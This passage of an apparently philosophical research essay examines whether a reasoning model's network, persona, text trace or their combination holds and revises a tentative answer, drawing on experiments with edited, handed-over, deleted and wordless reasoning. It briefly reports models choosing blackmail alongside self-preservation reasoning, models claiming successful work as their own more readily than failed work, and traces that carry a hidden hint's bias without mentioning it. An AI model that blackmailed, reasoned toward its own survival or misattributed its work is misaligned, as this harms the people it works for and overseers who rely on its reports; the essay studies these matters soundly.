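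They were also about equally good with their own traces and with other models' traces, which suggests that they were looking for anything unusual rather than for their own writing style. When Napa and colleagues told them that a trace contained an irrelevant extra step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. For a reworded or missing step, the figure was in the low single digits. They would probably not recognize a changed number in a relevant sentence, such as 90 in place of 100, as someone else's edit. They might still correct the number, but that wouldn't mean they denied having written it.

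In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured those two reactions separately. They collected trivial preferences that a model expressed consistently across seven rewordings, such as indie games over blockbuster games. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice as reasoning, as the start of a reply or as an earlier reply. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text. With more explicit prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Newer, stronger models released since may do better still. However, the reasoning in this test was a visible block of text imitating a hidden trace.

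The model often returned to its usual preference without saying that anyone had tampered with the text. With inserted reasoning, it did so in 25% of cases, and in another 11% it called the text foreign but went along with it anyway. The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether the model flagged it, while the preference expressed in the text mainly affected whether the model returned to its usual one. Either a persona with stable tastes or a network with a fixed bias towards certain answers would explain that return well.

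A claim of authorship isn't always reliable evidence of a record, either. On software tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. A model that disowned "so the answer is 100" after finding the mistake might be doing the same.

The past-endorsement condition therefore fits the network better than the trace, because the small difference between an endorsed 100 and an inserted one is in the activations. If Otto-style belief requires past endorsement, the trace alone can't meet that requirement. If it doesn't, an inserted 90 can become the coupled system's tentative answer as soon as the network starts to rely on it.

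### A second model takes over

A handover removes the first network and passes its text to a second model. If the trace holds the tentative answer, the second model should receive the answer with the text. If the network holds it, the second model starts without an answer of its own and has to read one in the text or work one out. The persona could survive the handover if the second model can write the same character.

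Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, split each trace from three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models progressively more of it. The weaker models either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning. With the complete trace, they nearly matched the stronger models. On competition mathematics, the gap averaged 0.17 percentage points, even though the weakest model, with 0.6 billion weights, solved only about 16% of these problems on its own.

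The partial traces show where that success came from. Cheng, Chen and colleagues examined mathematics problems that the stronger model got right and the weaker one got right at some point. When the weaker model had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer, so it was mostly reading the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point, so it was mostly using the stronger model's working to reach the answer. It could probably have solved some of these problems without help.

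Results on other tasks were less clear-cut. On multiple-choice questions, 64% of the first correct forced answers came before the trace had stated the answer, partly because the weaker models already knew some of the material. Results on logic puzzles with many-part answers were in between. Forced answers first became correct when about 83% of the parts had appeared in the trace, compared with 38% when the model could continue.

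Suppose the second model receives the price trace up to "so the answer is 100". If it must reply immediately and gives 100, it has probably read the answer, as a colleague would read it off a whiteboard. If it continues with "Wait" and reaches 96, it has used the text without adopting the conclusion. Saying that it inherited the answer would seem to require that it received something from the first model that an ordinary reader wouldn't get.

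A closer relationship between the models might provide that. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, had small models continue reasoning begun by larger ones, from the same family or another. They conclude that handovers work better within a family, but their own accuracy figures don't clearly support this:

| Start of the reasoning (75%) | Continued by | Accuracy | Gain over working alone |
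|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 1B | 55.3% | 19.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 16.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 1B | 42.0% | 5.7 points |

With Gemma's reasoning, the model from the same family gained slightly more, and with Llama's, the model from a different family did. None of these were reasoning models, so this isn't strong evidence against a family advantage, but it gives no reason to think that a model gets anything extra from reasoning written by a model in its own family.

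A trace can pass on a leaning before it states any answer. Macar and colleagues had a model answer multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and picked traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of each trace after the same question without the hint. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the same model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Part of this increase comes from selecting traces that ended in the hinted answer. But because the new run's input didn't include the hint, only the transferred sentences could have carried the bias.

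### Taking the text away

Deleting the line about 100 should delete the answer if only that line holds it. Macar and colleagues tested how well sentences survive deletion by removing a sentence, regenerating the rest of the trace, and looking for a later sentence with a similar meaning. If they found one, they regenerated from there, counting the rounds until the idea stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Statements of a plan were harder to remove and affected that choice more.

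An idea that comes back after deletion had some support outside the deleted sentence, but it needn't have been a stored opinion. If someone deletes "100" from the price trace and regenerates from "is", the network writes "100" again 70% of the time. On average it would come back

$$\frac{0.7}{1 - 0.7} \approx 2.3$$

times before something else replaced it, even if nothing remembered the deleted word. The earlier text and the weights are enough to produce it again.

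Some models pass a vector from one intermediate step to the next instead of choosing a token, so there are no words to delete. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a very small, three-layer model of this kind on chains of arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 50 counts. In a typical two-step problem, the model multiplies 3 by 7 and adds 1, giving 22, then multiplies 22 by 4 and adds 1, giving 89, or 39 after subtracting 50.

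The middle result, 22 in this example, was readable from the activations throughout the six wordless steps. The model also used it, since accuracy fell to 3.8% when Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to those steps and the markers around them. A network can therefore hold a number and use it later without writing it down, which the strictest version of the trace account rules out.

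However, the model didn't keep a full record of its work. On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. The model could partly do without a full record because taking remainders discards information. For example, if the next step multiplies by 10, the result depends only on the earlier number's remainder after division by 5.

Defenders of the trace can reply that the vectors are a trace in a private notation, since each one is passed forward as input. This is a reasonable extension of the whiteboard story, but accepting it means dropping the claim that the answer is in text. The persona account does worse, because no character says anything during the six steps and so there is no one the 22 could belong to. The 22 is also a correct intermediate result, like the 120 in the price trace, rather than an answer that the model later abandons.

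Text-diffusion models draft a whole passage and improve it over several rounds, and some designs can replace words they have already written. Such a model could change "100" to "96" in place, with no "Wait" in between. The 100 would then be gone from the text, and also from the network's activations if the network recomputes them in every round. The character in the finished text would never have made the mistake. But the draft containing 100 would have been the input to the next round, so the text and the network could both have held 100 for one round.

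After the reply, a product may keep the trace for the next turn, replace it with a summary or delete it. This choice can't change what held 100 earlier, because the answer is already 96 by then, but it does affect whether any record of the mistake remains. Even a careful reader can't recover the first answer from a summary that contains only "the price is 96." In 2026, for example, OpenAI published the reasoning behind a famous geometry proof as a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, according to Quanta Magazine.

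Deleting the trace can leave information about it in the network. The network computed the activations for the reply "96" while the trace was still available, so they may contain information about the earlier answer, 100. If the service removes the trace but keeps those activations, the running instance might still have some record of its first answer. If the service recomputes them from the shortened conversation, that record is lost, and a user who then asked "Did you consider any other answer?" would be talking to a character with no access to its own mistake. The visible text would be identical in both cases, so comparing the replies to that question would test what the activations preserve.

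The table sets out what each account predicts and which of them the results fit.

| Intervention | Network | Persona | Trace | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a step | Returns to its own answer | Keeps what suits the character | Follows the new words | Models do both, and many steps have little effect. Fits the network and trace together |
| Insert a line and ask who wrote it | Compares it with earlier activations | Disowns what is out of character | Treats all lines alike | Altered activations change the claim (network), stable tastes return (network or persona), and most edits pass unnoticed (trace) |
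| Give the trace to another model | New instance reads or recalculates | Continues if the second model can write the same character | Answer arrives with the words | Forced models mostly read the answer in mathematics, and free ones build on the working. Fits network and trace |
| Delete a sentence | Idea may return | Idea returns if it suits the character | Idea goes, unless other lines support it | Plans often return and talk of survival soon goes. Fits all three |
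| Reason without words | Results remain in activations | No character to hold them | No results, unless vectors count as a trace | The latest results remain. Fits the network, and a broad version of the trace account |

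## What a revision is, and who made it

To revise an answer from 100 to 96, something has to hold 100 first and then hold 96 instead. Whether "Wait" and the correction after it mark a revision therefore depends on what held 100, and the same words could appear even if nothing had revised its answer.

### One correction on four accounts

On the network account, the running instance revises its answer by adding to its key-value cache, where the activations that favoured 100 remain. To tell whether it has given up 100, it is better to test whether the old entries still determine its answer than whether it ignores them, because a pass that rejects 100 probably has to read the 100 first. Researchers could alter the cached activations at "is" and "100" so that they favour 90. Just after "so the answer is 100", this might raise the probability that the model says 90, when forced to answer, from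 1% to 40%. If the same alteration at the end of the trace raises it only to 2%, the instance no longer relies on its old state and has given up its first answer.

If the instance's activations favoured 100 as the price, that instance made the error, and the same instance corrected it. The revision would be only apparent if the activations had favoured 96 from the start, or if they still favoured 100 after the trace switched to 96.

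A persona's revision happens in the portrayed thinking. A novelist can know from the first page who the murderer is and still write a detective who suspects the butler before working out the truth, and in the story the detective really does change her mind. Likewise, the character in the price trace made a mistake and corrected it, even if the network could have given 96 all along. If the character were pretending, like a teacher who puts a deliberate mistake on the board and then "notices" it, the character would only seem to revise.

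It also wouldn't be a revision if one character wrote 100 and another wrote 96. Beckmann and Butlin compare a change of persona to the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe. Gage is usually thought to have remained the same person, although people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". He kept his memories, just as a new persona can draw on everything cached under the old one. Beckmann and Butlin count this against treating each persona as a separate mind, because that mind would begin already connected to another's mental life. A careful character who took over at "Wait" would be correcting another character's mistake while apparently remembering it as its own.

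If the trace is only a store, nothing revises the tentative answer. The line about 100 stays and another line is added after it. Even when a text-diffusion model overwrites 100 with 96, the page changes only as a whiteboard does when somebody wipes it. On this account, nothing made a mistake, and a real revision is no different from an apparent one, because two identical pages store the same thing however they were produced.

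A coupled system revises by correcting its own notes, as Otto would by crossing out a wrong address. The system made the error when it wrote 100 and was ready to act on it. It corrected the error when the network read that line, found a reason against it and wrote something that later passes relied on instead. If 96 replaces 100 in the trace but the model still replies 100, the system only seems to have revised its answer.

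It may be hard to find anyone inside a coupled system who changed their mind. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares a language model to a relay jury, in which the panels keep changing, nobody presides, and only the notes on a shared table persist. Suppose one panel writes "guilty", and the next reads the notes and writes "not guilty". The jury has reversed its decision, although no juror has changed their mind. A coupled system could revise its answer in the same way, but that won't satisfy anyone who thinks changing one's mind requires a single continuing subject.

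### Do changes of approach help?

If corrections never improved a model's answers, they would be poor evidence that anything in it was responding to reasons. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained small models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and tested a saved copy, or checkpoint, after every 50 training steps. GPT-4o judged whether each trace had abandoned one approach for another, which they call a shift. For a problem to produce a genuine "aha" at checkpoint $k$, they required

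$$P_i(\text{correct}) < \delta_1 \quad \text{and} \quad P_i(\text{shift}) < \delta_2 \quad \text{for every } i < k$$

$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct}) > \delta_3$$

where the $\delta$s are thresholds. Earlier versions of the model must have nearly always failed the problem and seldom changed approach on it. At checkpoint $k$, traces with a shift must be right more often than traces overall. With $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ at 1/8 and eight attempts per checkpoint, the earlier versions must have failed every time without a single shift. The definition fitted only 1.79% of samples.

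This definition of an "aha" requires a new ability, but a model can revise an answer without gaining one. A model that could already solve percentage problems would never have an "aha" on the price question, even if it genuinely corrected its slip. The definition also applies to a problem at a stage of training, so no single trace can meet it.

For the smallest model, 2.6% of traces with a shift reached the right answer, compared with 16.4% of the others. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because about five-sixths of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics the figures were 14% and 33%, while in crosswords the shifted traces did better, at 20% against 10%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between problems and in the randomness of sampling, shifts were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 8 percentage points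 in mathematics and no clear difference in crosswords. The drop doesn't show that shifting does harm, since a model may change approach mainly when its reasoning is already going badly.

They also ran the model again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The researchers supplied the doubt, but the model could still deserve credit for the corrections, just as a pupil deserves credit for finding a mistake after a teacher says "check that". The right answers it lost show that a model can also change its answer without a good reason.

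### A "wait" before or after the jump

Sometimes a "wait" comes too late to have caused any change of answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces short at successive points, forced an answer each time and recorded the probability of the correct one. This probability often jumped. They located the jump by comparing the average probability over the four steps before and after each point. If the probability of 96 was 5%, 10%, 10% and 15% before a point and 85%, 90%, 90% and 95% after it, the jump would be 80 percentage points. They call a "wait" before the largest jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall", because the later ones usually introduce a check on an answer the model has already reached.

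R1-32B and s1.1-32B were built from the same network, but R1-32B had trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples and s1.1-32B on only about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits", but R1-32B's were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points within the next 384 tokens. A model can evidently learn to write "wait" without becoming equally good at the corrections that are supposed to follow.

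The labels depend only on position, so a "wait" counts as a rethink even if it had nothing to do with the jump. A separate test provides some causal evidence. When the researchers stopped R1-32B from using words associated with wrong answers, including "wait" and "but", its average score on three sets of questions fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, so at least some of these words, or the text they introduce, seem to help. Many checks may be unnecessary, though. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering models towards higher confidence after an answer partway through a trace, the models proposed about four fewer answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

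Hwang and colleagues' curve also tracks only the probability of the correct answer. A low probability for 96 could mean that the model favours 100 or that it has no answer yet. A jump therefore shows that the model has come to favour 96, but not that it has abandoned another answer. In the price trace, "Wait" would be a rethink if forced answers switched to 96 only after the 120 appeared in the text. If they switched before "Wait", the network might have had nothing left to correct, even though the answer in the trace was still 100.

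### Better answers that models find and drop

A model can also find a better answer and fail to keep it. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave eleven models 400 rebuses, which are puzzles that encode a word or phrase in pictures or in the layout of letters. For example, "stand" written above "I" means "I understand". They divided each trace into states, consisting of the current answer, the evidence for it and how well the two fit together. The quality of a state is

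$$Q = \frac{q_A + q_E + q_V}{3}$$

where $q_A$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $q_E$ and $q_V$ score the evidence and the fit from 0 to 1. A wrong answer that rests on a few relevant clues and partly fits them might score (0 + 0.25 + 0.5)/3 = 0.25. The right answer with most of the clues and a good fit would score about 0.92.

Later reasoning dropped between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better states that the traces had reached, depending on the model. Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest rate, dropping 653 of 1,084. Between 32.7% and 66.9% of the traces that explicitly identified a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Some of these figures may describe summaries rather than full traces, since the visible reasoning averaged 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 19,200 for Kimi K3.

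On the persona account, dropping an answer is an ordinary lapse, in which a character has a good idea and lets it go. But the network may never have favoured that answer as the solution. Han and colleagues' experiment showed that activations can determine which candidate a model mentions next with almost no effect on its final answer. Guo and colleagues say they can't tell from their observations of the text whether a genuine insight occurred inside the model.

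### When the text and the activations come apart

Suppose the activations favour 100 up to the word "Wait" and 96 once the reason is in the text. Then the running instance, the persona and the coupled system have all revised their answer. The word "Wait" alone doesn't identify such a case, because Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking in the text doesn't reliably coincide with a shift in what a probe reads from the activations.

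If only the text changes, the accounts differ on whether the answer was revised. The network might favour 96 throughout while the trace gives 100 and then changes to 96. The character has made a mistake and corrected it, but the running instance has done neither. If the model would already have answered 96 when forced to answer just after "100", the coupled system never relied on that note and has corrected only its notes. The trace can also change to 96 while the activations still favour 100 and the model replies 100. The character then appears to have learned something and immediately forgotten it, and neither the instance nor the coupled system has revised its answer.

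The activations can also change on their own. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model with 3.5 billion weights that reasons without writing anything. It passes its internal state through the same block of layers again and again:

$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the state after $i$ rounds, $R$ is the repeated block, and $C$ and the softmax function turn the state into probabilities for the next token. Training used varying numbers of rounds, so $p_i$ is what the model would output if it stopped at round $i$.

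The model first favoured "fish" when asked how starfish are classified, and later switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye gave it 260 four-option questions, with 30 rounds each. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three rounds in a row and a different answer later did the same and became the final one. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as with "fish". The new answer was right only 52% of the time, so the model often replaced one wrong answer with another.

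This is the best evidence that a network can revise an answer without any text or character. Each new state also replaces the last one as the input to the next round, whereas an ordinary model's cache keeps the old entries. In an ordinary model, a silent revision might look like a trace that ends at 100 followed by a reply of 96. A reader could suppose that the character had reconsidered without the text showing it, as characters in novels do. The coupled system would have given an answer that contradicts its notes and left the notes uncorrected.

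Finally, the text might go from 100 to 96 and back to 100. Guo and colleagues print a trace that goes through alternatives and returns to its first answer, which was right. Cheng and colleagues count the different answers in each trace, so their figures can't show how often this happens. The character has changed its mind twice, perhaps returning to 100 for a better reason. For the running instance, it matters whether later passes draw on the old state or work out 100 from scratch.

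Guo and colleagues stopped traces where the model had noticed a conflict but still had a wrong answer. The model then continued either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a standard description of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong answer in 56.7% of 60 cases with its earlier reasoning and in 25.0% without it. Qwen 3.8 Max kept it in 47.7% of 44 cases with the reasoning and in 9.1% without it. Removing the reasoning made the models abandon the wrong answer much more often, but they found the right one only slightly more often (18.3% instead of 10.0% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and 15.9% instead of 11.4% for Qwen 3.8 Max).

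The old text therefore seems to help an answer persist after the model has detected a problem with it. Removing the text also removes the activations computed from it, so the result is clearer evidence that the coupled system holds the answer than that either part does alone. The table shows what each account implies about the four cases.

| What changes | Running instance | Persona | Text as store | Coupled system |
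|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and activations | Revises | Revises | Gains a line | Revises |
| Only the text | Doesn't revise | Revises, at least in the portrayal | Gains a line | Changes only its notes |
| Only the activations | Revises | Revises only if later words imply it | Stays the same | Overrules its notes |
| Text returns to 100 | Revises twice if the activations follow the text | Changes its mind twice | Gains a second line with 100 | Restores an old answer if it relies on it again |

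### Several holders for several purposes

We may not need to choose a single candidate. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what a chatbot's "I" refers to and considers candidates much like Chalmers's. He calls it wrong-headed to ask which is correct, because that assumes people have to choose.

When a chatbot says that an interaction will help it improve, "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, because any resulting training would come too late to affect that conversation. When it explains what it meant by an earlier remark, "I" refers to something within the conversation. Similarly, "I often slip on percentages" could be about the weights, but "I got that wrong a moment ago" would have to be about something that held both answers, 100 and 96. Shanahan leaves reasoning models out of his discussion, so applying his view to traces extends it.

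*Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels of analysis for counting language models, inspired partly by an analogy with software. A word processor can be counted as one product, several versions or thousands of installed copies, depending on why someone is counting. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six coherent ways other researchers have framed an AI's self, including as the weights, the instance, the character and the wider system around the model.

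Pluralism about the holder would apply the same idea to the tentative answer. A reader predicting the next sentence of the price trace could attribute the answer of 100 to the character. An engineer investigating why the model favoured 100 could attribute it to the running instance, and a researcher predicting the effect of an edit could attribute it to the coupled system.

Critics can object that pluralism abandons the question, since someone who asks who was wrong about the price learns only that the answer depends on why they are asking. Pluralism also seems to turn one mistake into three. The pluralist can answer that there is one mistake with three descriptions, just as a move in football can be both a player's error and the team's. That works when the text and activations change together, but not when only the text changes, because then the character has made a mistake that the network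 hasn't.

Some purposes also seem to require one answer. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, proposes counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Suppose a shop's model calculates a price of 96 in its trace and then charges the customer 100. Whether it cheated the customer or made a mistake may depend on whether the agent that believed the price was 96 is the same one that charged 100. A court can't leave that question open just because engineers and readers have different interests.

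The pluralist's best reply is that once we choose a purpose, we have also settled which holder counts. A court could look for a coherent bundle of beliefs and desires, even if something else better predicts the next sentence. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that such bundles are hard to isolate, partly because AI systems are easy to copy and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. But insisting on the same holder for every purpose wouldn't make the court's job much easier.

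Whether pluralism answers the question depends on the version. Shanahan deliberately gives up the question, since he thinks every candidate for the self dissolves under close examination. Levels like those of Jones and colleagues can keep the question by making it more specific, provided people choose the level before they see the result. Otherwise, a defender of any candidate could find a purpose for which that candidate was the holder. The purpose also can't change what the activations favoured at "is". If they favoured 96 throughout, the running instance did not revise its answer, even if a reader has good reason to say that the character did.
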